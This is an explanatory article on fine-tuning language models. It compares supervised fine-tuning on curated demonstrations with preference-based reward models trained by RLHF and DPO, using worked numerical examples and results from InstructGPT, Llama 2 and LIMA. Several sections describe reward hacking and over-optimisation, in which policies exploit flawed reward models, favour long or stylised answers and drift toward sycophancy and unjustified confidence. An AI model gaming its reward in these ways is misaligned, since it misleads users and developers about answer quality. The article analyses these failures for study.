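# Simple Human Feedback for Fine-Tuning Language Models, Compared with Preference-Based Reward Models

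## How human judgement becomes a training signal

Fine-tuning is the training stage that turns a general text predictor into a usable assistant, and much of it relies on evidence from people about what a good answer looks like. Developers usually gather this evidence by asking people either to write example answers for the model to copy or to pick the better of two answers to the same question. The picks normally train a separate *reward model*, a network that learns to score any answer, and its scores then guide the language model's training. This arrangement works, but it is expensive and has many parts. Chat products also collect cheaper evidence, such as thumbs-up clicks, accepted suggestions and irritated replies. Whether this evidence can serve the same purpose depends on what each kind of signal records and how much work it takes to train on it.

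### From text prediction to a policy

In *pretraining*, a neural network processes a large body of text and adjusts its internal numbers so that each next token (a word or piece of a word) becomes more probable given the tokens before it. The result, a *base model*, continues text but does not necessarily answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the example of a base model that is asked "What is the capital of France?" and continues with the capitals of Germany and Italy, as a quiz sheet might. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, call this an objective mismatch, because pretraining captures the statistics of language while the user has a different goal. Developers cannot simply train on the user's goal, because for many tasks, including the paper's example of humour, nobody can write that goal as a formula.

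Take a humbler case. A cook types: "My recipe says 180 °C. What is that in Fahrenheit?" That text is the *prompt*, and whatever the model produces is the *response*. Here are two candidates:

- **Answer A:** "356 °F. On most ovens, set the dial to 350."
- **Answer B:** "Multiply by 9, divide by 5 and add 32."

Both are true, but B leaves the cook to do the arithmetic.

A language model builds an answer one token at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary (32,000 of them in the LLaMA model that Chaudhari and colleagues cite), draws one, appends it to the text and repeats. Multiplying the probabilities of the drawn tokens gives the probability of the whole response, so the model assigns a probability π(y | x) to each possible response y to a prompt x. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, a rule that assigns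 probabilities in this way is called a *policy*. Fine-tuning changes the probabilities that the policy assigns.

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers. Suppose a person has supplied the short answer "356 °F", and the model splits it into "356", "°F" and an end marker, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The whole answer then has a probability of 0.36. The SFT loss, the number that training reduces, is the sum of the negative logarithms of the three probabilities: 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11, or 1.02. If training raises the probabilities to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, the answer's probability rises to 0.68 and the loss falls to 0.38. As Lambert notes, pretraining uses the same loss function. In SFT, however, developers leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum so that the model learns to produce answers and not users' questions. SFT treats a near miss such as "357 °F" the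 same as an irrelevant answer, because neither is the example.

A *reward* is a number that expresses how good a response is. Chaudhari and colleagues describe SFT as copying behaviour that people find desirable without stating what makes it desirable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgements to estimate the standard behind them as a reward function, then trains the policy to score well on it. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the tokens of high-scoring responses more probable.

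The danger is that the reward is only an estimate. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, describe how this goes wrong: the data are sparse, so the reward model has to extrapolate to responses unlike any that people judged, and the policy drifts towards exactly those responses, where it collects high scores for poor answers. That is a case of *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured reward in ways that do not serve what the reward was meant to stand for. The usual safeguard is to keep a frozen copy of the starting policy, the *reference model* π₀, typically the model as it stood after SFT, and to charge the policy for moving away from it. Training then maximises

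average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence term is the average of log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they become more different. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from π₀.

Suppose, as a toy example, that A and B are the only possible responses, the reference model gives A a probability of 0.4, A earns a reward of 1 and B earns 0, and β is 0.5. A policy that matches the reference model scores 0.40. One that always answers A earns the full reward but loses 0.46 to the *KL penalty*, which leaves 0.54. The best policy gives A a probability of about 0.83 and scores 0.63. With β at 2, the best policy raises that probability only to 0.52. The penalty therefore keeps the policy from relying entirely on the reward model, but a high β also keeps it from learning much.

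Where the judged responses come from also matters. *On-policy* training uses new responses from the current model, while *offline* training uses a fixed set collected earlier. Lambert notes that people who work on preference data use "on-policy" loosely, for responses from the same family of models and not only from its latest version.

### Six ways to record an opinion about an oven

The cook's question could leave behind any of the following records.

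| Form of feedback | What the person does | What goes on record |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Writes or chooses an answer to imitate | The prompt, with "That is 356 °F; 350 on the dial is close enough." |
| Comparison | Reads A and B and picks one | A is better than B |
| Rating | Scores one answer from 1 to 5 | B: 3 |
| Binary label | Marks one answer good or bad | B: bad |
| Written correction | Edits B | B, and the new version "Multiply by 9, divide by 5 and add 32, which gives 356 °F." |
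| Unprompted reaction | Carries on with the conversation | B, and the reply "I just need the number." |

A *demonstration* requires the most from a person, who has to know the answer and phrase it well. Judging an answer is easier. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add that a judge need not be able to perform the task nearly optimally, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. Lambert also says it is far easier for both people and models to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one, and considers this a core reason why preference data work so well.

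A *comparison* records only which of two answers the person preferred, so the winner may still be wrong. If the two candidates had been "375 °F" and "500 °F", the cook could have picked the closer one and the record would look the same. Some early chat-model projects used an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but according to Lambert they then reduced the answer to a win or loss before training the reward model.

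*Ratings* and *binary labels* apply to a single response on its own. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) divides feedback into relations between several outputs and properties of one output, and describes properties as more informative but harder to collect. That seems right for a careful score on a scale but doubtful for a thumbs-up, which only requires the person to read one answer and tap the screen once. As data, a binary label is a rating with two possible values. *UNA* (2024), a framework that trains on several kinds of feedback with one method, treats it this way and converts a thumbs-up into a score of 1. The person giving the label still needs their own standard for a good answer, and standards differ, so an impatient cook marks B as bad while a cook who likes to know the formula marks it as good.

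*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a demonstration as independent of any particular attempt, and a correction as an improvement on an existing one. So the cook who makes a *written correction* to B supplies a text to imitate and also, without being asked, a comparison between the new version and the old.

The *unprompted reaction* is a case of *implicit feedback*, which is evidence of approval or disapproval in what users do or say anyway. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) formalises how this differs from a button press. The value of a button press can be used directly in training, but a statistical model first has to interpret an implicit signal. The paper suggests a sentiment classifier, which would turn a remark into −1, 0 or +1. This step can lose a lot of information. A human who reads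 "I just need the number" sees at once that B failed and why, but a classifier looking for angry words might well return 0.

### Three meanings of "simple"

Researchers and product teams call all sorts of feedback simple, and they do not always mean the same thing.

Sometimes they mean *effort for the person*. Metz and colleagues include this among their criteria for good feedback as "ease", defined as the mental effort and time needed to give it. Their scale runs from reactions people would have had anyway to work that calls for concentration or creativity.

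*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes two basic shapes of feedback data. *Paired* data consist of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response. *Unpaired* data consist of a prompt, one response and a label. Paired data are harder to collect because someone must obtain two responses to the same prompt and have a person look at both, which seldom happens in ordinary chatbot use. *RLBFF* (2025), which draws on written comments, likewise finds response pairs unnatural in most settings where people give textual feedback online. Pairs are easy to turn into unpaired data. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* does this by keeping one response at random from each pair in an existing dataset, and then trains a reward model on the result. This conversion assumes that the winner of a comparison is "good" and the loser "bad", although nobody judged either response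 by itself. Unpaired data can be turned into pairs only if two people happen to have asked the same thing.

Sometimes they mean the *training machinery*. SFT needs one model and a file of examples. RLHF, as Lambert describes it, trains several models in sequence and then links them in a complex online optimisation, during which the policy keeps generating new text.

These three do not always go together. The cook who replies "I just need the number" makes no extra effort, because that message was the natural next thing to type, but using it for training takes work. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) deals with messages of this sort. In its example, a user asks for a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet, gets a full sentence and complains. The method adds the complaint to the model's context and recomputes the probability of every token in the original response. Training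 then reinforces the tokens that have become more likely. This requires no reward model or second response, but analysing a conversation token by token takes much more work than counting clicks.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), by contrast, trains the policy directly on comparisons. It needs no reward model and can fairly be called simple in that respect, but it still needs paired responses. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as an obstacle to fitting a model to one individual, because DPO requires a winning and a losing response to the same prompt, and a single user's history does not contain such pairs.

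Tapping a heart button under a response is about as easy as giving feedback gets, and it produces unpaired data. Yet a developer can train a reward model on those taps and run full reinforcement learning against it, as *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* does, which makes the training as complex as in standard RLHF. Demonstrations require the most work from the person but the simplest training. A claim that a method is "simpler than RLHF" is therefore unclear unless it specifies whether the method saves work for the user, the team that collects the data or the engineers who run the training.

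### The trouble with "binary feedback"

The phrase "binary feedback" is confusing because it has two common meanings and at least one rarer one. In two papers from May 2026, Ma and colleagues use it for thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks on individual responses, while Wu and colleagues use it for a 0 or a 1 that records which of two responses a person preferred. Both uses are reasonable, since each signal takes one of two values, and Metz and colleagues apply the word "binary" to both in a single paragraph. *RLBFF* uses the phrase in a third sense, for a yes or no on whether a response satisfies one stated principle, such as correctness. Ma and colleagues also don't collect any actual thumbs-up or thumbs-down marks in their study. Their method counts the target user's own past writing as approved and other people's writing as (loosely) disapproved, then corrects for the tastes that the user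 and the other people share.

The wording matters because it can lead readers to apply a result to the wrong kind of feedback. *Align Anything* (2024) reports that a small amount of written feedback did better than a larger amount of "binary feedback". The binary feedback in that experiment consisted of preference pairs, so the result has no direct bearing on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Kaufmann and colleagues avoid the problem by listing "binary trajectory comparisons" and "binary critique" as separate types. For a language model, a trajectory is a response. Plainer terms can make the same distinction. A *comparison* is a judgement that one of two responses to the same prompt is better. A *binary label* is a judgement that a single response is good or bad.

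## From comparisons to a reward model to a trained policy

The standard RLHF pipeline begins with an SFT model. Developers sample two or more responses to each prompt, and a labeller, usually a paid contractor, picks the better one. Developers then train the reward model on many thousands of these comparisons before starting reinforcement learning.

### From a choice to a score

To build the reward model, developers usually copy the SFT model, remove the final layer, which produces next-token probabilities, and put in one that outputs a single number. That number is the score r(x, y) of response y to prompt x. The labeller supplied only a choice and never a score, so training needs a formula that links the two. Most teams use the *Bradley–Terry* model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way of ranking items from paired comparisons:

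P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)).

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), a function that turns any number into a probability. The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the labeller's actual choice. With y⁺ for the winner and y⁻ for the loser:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

Suppose the untrained model scores the cook's Answer A at 1.2 and Answer B at 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so the model gives A a 69% chance of winning. The loss is 0.37 if the labeller picks A and 1.17 if the labeller picks B. When the labeller picks A, the training step raises A's score and lowers B's, in proportion to the 31% probability the model gave B. If the scores move to 1.3 and 0.3, the predicted chance that A wins rises to 73% and the loss falls to 0.31. Pairs that the model already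 predicts correctly with high confidence have little effect on training.

Only the difference between the scores enters the formula. Add 5 to both and they become 6.2 and 5.4, which still differ by 0.8, so the probability and the loss stay the same. The constant can even be different for every prompt:

[r(x, y⁺) + c(x)] − [r(x, y⁻) + c(x)] = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻).

Comparisons therefore do not fix a zero point for the scores on each prompt. A pair of excellent answers and a pair of useless ones can produce the same data and the same scores. This does not harm the next stage of training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proved that adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes the average reward of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. The missing zero point does matter to anyone using the score as a grade, for instance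 to decide whether an answer is good enough to show to a user.

A trained reward model's scores may still track absolute quality more closely than its loss requires, because the same network scores every prompt. In *Llama 2*, a paper on Meta's chat models of that name, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) asked three annotators to grade answers from 1 to 7 and found that the reward models' scores followed the grades well. This is encouraging, but the Bradley–Terry loss does not guarantee the same result for other reward models.

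### Optimising the policy with PPO

No human labels anything during the reinforcement-learning stage. The policy answers a batch of prompts, and each response earns its score minus the KL penalty:

r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)].

For example, a response has a score of 1.2, and its probability is 0.36 under the reference model and 0.68 under the current policy. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.06, which reduces the score to 1.14.

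The usual algorithm is *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO). Because the policy draws its tokens at random, there is no direct way to calculate how a small change in its parameters would change the reward, so PPO learns from trial responses. An additional network, the value function, predicts the reward from the text so far. PPO makes a response's tokens more probable if the reward is higher than predicted (for example, 1.14 when the prediction was 0.7) and less probable if it is lower.

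PPO also limits the size of each update. With the threshold of 0.2 that Touvron and colleagues used, raising a token's probability from 0.5 stops improving the objective once it passes 0.6. This limit keeps the policy close to its version just before the update, while the KL penalty keeps it close to the version at the start of the run. The run needs four networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value function.

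### InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set the template for this process in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, where they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 to make InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. Most of the prompts came from customers trying earlier models on OpenAI's website. The SFT stage used demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, the reward model used rankings for 33,000, and PPO used 31,000 prompts with no human labels.

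Each labeller ranked four to nine responses at a time. A ranking of four contains six comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so ranking produces many comparisons for little labelling work. But comparisons from the same ranking overlap heavily. When the team shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they kept all the comparisons for a prompt together in one training step.

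Labellers agreed with each other 73% of the time. To measure how well a reward model predicts the choices of people it was not trained on, the team split the labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 72% for labellers in the training groups and 70% for the others. The reward model thus predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller would have, but it still got more than a quarter of the choices wrong.

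Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 was given examples in its prompt. These figures overstate the effect of the comparisons, because InstructGPT had also learned from demonstrations and GPT-3 had not. A fairer baseline is the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, which was fine-tuned only on the demonstrations. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to this model about 73% of the time, so the comparisons and PPO did improve the answers considerably.

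PPO also made the model worse on some public language benchmarks, and the team had to mix ordinary pretraining updates into the run to recover most of the lost performance. Ouyang and colleagues say the model learned the preferences of their labellers and researchers. The labellers had not written most of the prompts, so they had to guess what the customer wanted, whereas a user who presses a thumbs-up button already knows what they wanted.

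### Llama 2 and the need for fresh comparisons

Touvron and colleagues collected 1,418,091 comparisons for Llama 2. An annotator wrote a prompt, read responses from two variants of the model and picked one. The team said they chose comparisons over other kinds of feedback mainly because comparisons allowed the greatest diversity of prompts. Presumably an annotator can get through more prompts by reading two responses to each than by ranking nine. The team did not argue that comparisons are more accurate than ratings, and left other schemes for future work.

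Annotators also marked how much better the winner was, on four levels from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". Other projects threw this information away, but Llama 2's reward models used it through a margin m:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) − m).

Adding a margin of 1 raises the loss for scores of 1.2 and 0.4 from 0.37 to 0.80, so training pushes the two scores further apart. The helpfulness reward model was also more accurate when the preference was stronger. On the helpfulness test set, it identified the preferred response in 81% of the "significantly better" pairs but in only 55% of the pairs at the lowest preference level, where random guessing would get 50%.

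The annotators worked in weekly batches because each round of training changed the kind of response the policy produced, and a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on responses unlike those it was trained on. Before each new round, the team therefore collected comparisons between responses from the latest models. Preference collection continued over five successive versions, with the reward models and chat models updated together.

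### DPO: no reward model, but still pairs

PPO searches by trial and error for the policy with the highest reward after the KL penalty. For any given reward function, however, mathematicians can write that policy down:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

The formula multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward, then divides by Z(x) so that the results add up to one. In the toy example of the KL penalty, with β at 0.5, the products are 0.4 × e² = 2.96 for A and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for B. A's share of the total is 0.83, which is the optimum in that example.

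For a real language model this is no use as it stands, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues solved the equation for the reward instead:

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

The awkward last term depends only on the prompt. It is a constant of the kind that cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, and when they put this expression for r into the reward-model loss, it disappears. What remains is the DPO loss:

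loss = −log σ(β log[π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)]).

The policy now scores a response by how much more probable the response has become since training began. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose A won the comparison and training raises its probability from 0.4 to 0.6, while B's falls from 0.6 to 0.4. With β at 0.5, the difference inside σ is 0.41 and the loss drops to 0.51.

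Each training step makes the winner more probable and the loser less probable, and the step is largest for pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the model could degenerate.

DPO removes the reward model, the value function and the need to generate responses during training. In the original paper's tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, it matched or beat PPO. DPO simplifies the engineers' work but not the annotators', because the subtraction inside its loss still requires pairs of responses. A later method, KTO, doesn't need pairs. DPO also keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption and any flaws in it.

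### Over-optimisation

A reward model can predict most human choices and still be a poor training target, because optimisation favours responses that the reward model overrates. This is called *over-optimisation*, and it is the form of reward hacking that researchers have measured most carefully.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed a true score to compare with the estimated one, but asking people at every step would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the gold model's scores for the results. They used both PPO and *best-of-n* sampling, which draws n responses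 and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

With both methods the gold score first rose and then fell as optimisation went on. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain in gold score followed

- d(a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling, and
- d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are constants that the researchers fitted to the data (with different values for the two methods). Roughly, a expresses how much the proxy gets right and b how fast its errors take over. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, best-of-n sampling peaks at d = 2 with a gain of 1.0, which corresponds to choosing among about 150 responses. At d = 3, or about 22,000 responses, the gain is down to 0.75. At d = 4 it is gone.

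Larger proxies had a smaller b. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved results substantially, while making four passes over the same comparisons was no better than making one.

In these experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A KL penalty made the policy stop earlier but did not improve the gold score at a given distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings. Touvron and colleagues found the penalty useful against reward hacking. Both findings can hold if the penalty helps mainly by stopping the policy before it moves too far.

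Fresh comparisons should help more. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same distance into k rounds, each with a new reward model, would add b·d·log k to the final gold score. They relied on simplifying assumptions and did not test this prediction, but it is consistent with the Llama 2 results. Touvron and colleagues saw no divergence between reward and human preference there, and suspected that their repeated updates were the reason.

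How far more data can postpone the peak was left unclear until Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, took up the same design with newer models. A gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 comparisons for proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The achievable gain grew roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence that the developers allow. If K is small, the policy cannot use all that the reward model has learned. If K is large, the data are the limit, and they are a stubborn one: going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M only from 2.5 to 3.6.

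The fit explained 97–99% of the variation with clean labels and about 95–96% when random noise had reversed a third of them. A curve in log M fit almost as well, so the steeply diminishing returns are more certain than the exact square root. Aouad and colleagues tested only best-of-n selection and a reweighting of existing responses. They did not train a policy or use human labels. If the law also holds for trained policies and human labels, a team with 100,000 comparisons that collects another 100,000 of the same kind would raise √log M by only 3%.

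Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO and related methods follow the same curve as reinforcement learning. It measured quality by having GPT-4 compare the models' answers with human-written ones, instead of using the gold score.

### Length, style and unfamiliar responses

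The best-known of the errors is favoring longer answers. Gao and colleagues explain that if longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model can learn that longer is better, and the policy then produces answers of lengths that nobody judged. They had seen policies in the InstructGPT setting write very long answers where a short one would have been preferable. The conditions for this error are common. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that longer responses are over-represented among the winners in preference datasets.

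Other errors are just as superficial. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures some of them by counting line breaks, exclamation marks and the asterisks that produce bold text. A reward model with these biases could give a higher score to a reply with "Sure! Great question!" and three paragraphs on the history of Fahrenheit than to one with just the "356 °F" that the cook needed.

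This is hard to fix because style is also part of the purpose. Lambert describes the preference stage of today's training as largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Some labellers find a well-laid-out answer more useful, and a comparison does not record whether they chose it for its layout or its content.

Correcting one bias at a time may not be enough either. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that optimisation then shifts to other features that correlate with quality. After a length correction, the most likely are sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) and a confident tone. This shift could leave users worse off, because unjustified confidence is harder to notice than extra length. For DPO-type methods, the 2024 scaling study found that a length correction did not fix over-optimisation and might have made it worse.

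These problems have persisted since 2022. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found sycophancy and overconfidence in state-of-the-art reward models, along with a sensitivity to the phrasing of particular language models. This sensitivity can inflate the scores of a policy that comes from the same base model as its reward model, because the familiar phrasing earns a high score whatever the quality of the answer.

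How often a reward model agrees with human choices varies a lot with the model and the subject. *DualEval* (2026) tested two reward models on prompts from a public arena where people vote between chatbots. A publicly available model picked the human's winner in 57% of coding pairs, which is close to guessing, and 71% of mathematics pairs. A proprietary model picked it in 74% and 88%. The samples were small, between 120 and 376 pairs per domain.

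Training data from the wrong domain is one cause of low accuracy. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them all on general instructions. Training on the two safety-focused datasets gave 74% and 75% accuracy, while training on the dataset from the same source as the test gave 82%. Another reward model had labelled the test pairs, so these figures measure agreement with that model and are only indirect evidence of how well the trained models would predict human preferences.

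Even when a reward model's accuracy is high, it only weakly predicts the quality of the trained policy. Touvron and colleagues expected that, other things being equal, a better reward model would directly produce a better chat model. *R-Align* (2026) tested this for *generative* reward models, which write out their reasoning before they judge. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy it trained was 0.37, 0.38 and 0.22 on three benchmarks. On the first, all the reward models scored between 73% and 76%, a range too narrow to show much correlation. But a stricter score that also took account of the reasoning had a correlation of 0.95 on that benchmark, so the reward models did differ in ways that accuracy missed. *UXBench Pro* (2026) cites a similar result from RMB, a benchmark of 49 real-world scenarios, where accuracy on pairs was also only weakly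 related to the quality of the final model.

### When no set of scores fits the choices

Bradley–Terry assumes that every response has a score and that the difference between two scores determines how often people prefer one to the other. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes two ways real preferences can violate this assumption. One is a cycle, in which people may prefer A to B for its brevity, B to C for its accuracy and C to A for its tone. No set of scores can fit these preferences, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

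The other is plain disagreement. Imagine three answers to the cook's question: the number, the number with the formula, and the formula alone. Of the labellers, 60% are in a hurry and rank them in that order. The other 40% like to learn something and put the number with the formula first, the formula second and the bare number last. The pooled comparisons come out like this:

| Answer | Against the number | Against the number with formula | Against the formula | Average |
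|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Number with formula | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Formula | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The bare number beats each rival by a clear majority. But a Bradley–Terry model trained on every pair equally often will give the top score to the number with the formula, because its fitted scores rank answers by average win rate. Social-choice theorists call this ordering the *Borda count*. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) explains that as the KL penalty weakens, RLHF moves all of the policy's probability to the Borda winner.

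This outcome depends on what else was in the pool, which weakens the case for defending it as a sensible compromise. If the developers had never sampled the formula on its own, the same labellers would have made the bare number the winner. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) therefore concludes that pooled comparisons do not yield a neutral "human preference", and that DPO has the same problem as a reward model. Part of this problem may have a technical remedy. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites work by Hollender and Kraiczy showing that a reweighted Bradley–Terry loss can be made to respect majorities.

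Comparisons also hide disagreement among annotators. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot reveal which groups of annotators exist and what each group likes. Finding this out requires rankings of three or more responses. InstructGPT's labellers produced such rankings, but the training loss split them into pairs.

Pukdee and colleagues found that when the assumption fails, a reward model converges on the Bradley–Terry model closest to the real preferences in KL divergence, with frequently compared pairs counting for more. More data does not remove the remaining error. In a simulation with about 131,000 comparisons, the predicted preference probabilities were off by 2.8 percentage points on average when the assumption held and by 6.6 when it did not.

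They also say the formula is safe if, for a given prompt, the winning and losing responses are independent of each other. Two separate draws from a model can come close to this, but a response and its edited version do not, because the winner is made from the loser. When the cook adds "which gives 356 °F" to Answer B, the two versions can be used in the usual loss like an ordinary comparison, but they are the kind of pair for which Pukdee and colleagues expect the Bradley–Terry model to be wrong.

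## Hand-curated fine-tuning datasets

A team that wants to avoid reward models and their errors can stop after SFT and put its effort into the demonstrations. Lambert recalls that after ChatGPT's release, the view that this was enough became popular, and many companies doubted that they needed RLHF at all. InstructGPT's demonstrations only prepared the model for later training stages. When a team stops after SFT, the demonstrations are the only fine-tuning data, so much depends on how people choose them and on what SFT can learn from them.

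### Choosing a thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on the best-known curated set, which has only 1,000 prompt-answer pairs. They used no preference comparisons or reward model.

| Source | Examples | Average answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology sites | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other sites | 200 | 530 |
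| wikiHow articles | 200 | 1,811 |
| Reddit's WritingPrompts forum | 150 | 274 |
| Super-Natural Instructions, an existing dataset | 50 | 92 |
| The researchers themselves | 200 | 334 |

The team wanted varied prompts but answers in a single style, that of a helpful assistant. They took high-scoring questions on many topics from Stack Exchange and kept the top answer if it scored at least 10. A script then dropped answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters, longer than 4,096, written in the first person, or dependent on other answers. It also removed links and images. The team picked Reddit examples by hand because the most popular replies there are often jokes. They wrote their own answers in a uniform tone, often acknowledging the question before answering it. Thirteen of their prompts were harmful or offensive requests, for which they wrote full or partial refusals.

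Larger collections also need a check for duplicates. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) began with about 90,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. Removing repeated queries and non-English text left about 50,000.

Rules like these reflect opinions about what a good answer is. A cook who asks for 180 °C in Fahrenheit wants "356 °F", which is almost 1,200 characters short of LIMA's minimum length. Four hundred Stack Exchange answers with scores of 10 or more represent at least 4,000 upvotes, so users' one-click votes helped select this set of demonstrations.

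### What the loss leaves out

Averaged over the N tokens of the answers, the SFT loss is:

loss = −(1/N) Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

This formula doesn't identify bad answers. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, then converts the scores into probabilities. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) gives the gradient for these scores. A training step raises the demonstrated token's score in proportion to one minus its probability, and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's own probability.

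Suppose the model gives "356" a probability of 0.5 as the first token, "The" 0.3 and "357" 0.05. The step pushes "356" up by 0.5 units, "The" down by 0.3 and "357" down by 0.05. "The" is pushed down six times as much as "357" because it was six times as likely, even though "The" could have begun the correct response "The answer is 356 °F" and "357" is an error. Lambert contrasts this with RLHF, which works on whole responses and also trains the model on what to avoid.

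The loss also gives every token the same weight. In "That is 356 °F; 350 on the dial is close enough", the number the cook needs has the same weight as the semicolon. Long answers have more influence because they contain more tokens. The wikiHow articles are a fifth of LIMA's examples but, judging by average lengths, about half of its answer tokens.

Researchers have proposed many other ways to weight tokens, and they disagree about which tokens should count more. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) sorts tokens into groups, such as answer, citation and prose, and balances the loss between them. *PriFT* (2026) describes several schemes that use the model's own predictions. One of them, Dynamic Fine-Tuning, multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model already gave it. A token with a probability of 0.5 contributes 0.35 instead of 0.69,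 and one with a probability of 0.01 contributes 0.05 instead of 4.6. Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning gives more weight to positions where the model is unsure what comes next, which Dynamic Fine-Tuning often gives less weight. A token the model found unlikely may be the fact the example should teach or an annotator's mistake, and the model's probabilities do not distinguish the two.

### LIMA's results

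Zhou and colleagues gave 300 test prompts to LIMA and five other models and asked crowd workers to pick the better response or call a tie. The workers judged LIMA's response equal to or better than GPT-4's for 43% of the prompts, Claude's for 46%, Bard's for 58%, and that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, for 65%. They preferred GPT-4's response for the remaining 57% of prompts in its comparison with LIMA. They also tended to prefer LIMA to Alpaca 65B, which was fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

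Of the models compared with LIMA, only Alpaca has the same base model. The others also differ in pretraining, so LIMA's advantage over DaVinci003 does not show that RLHF is unnecessary. A direct test would have applied RLHF to LIMA and compared the two versions. InstructGPT's developers had made a similar comparison earlier, and the RLHF version performed much better.

To find out why so few examples worked, the team trained 7-billion-parameter models on different datasets and had ChatGPT grade their answers from 1 to 6:

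- **Quality:** 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples beat 2,000 unfiltered ones by half a point.
- **Diversity:** the filtered Stack Exchange examples also beat 2,000 wikiHow articles, whose prompts are all "how to" questions. Zhou and colleagues admit that the two sites differ in other ways.
- **Quantity:** up to 16 times as many filtered Stack Exchange examples brought no improvement.

ChatGPT may have given higher scores for the same length and tone that the filters had selected, so the half-point gain does not necessarily reflect better accuracy.

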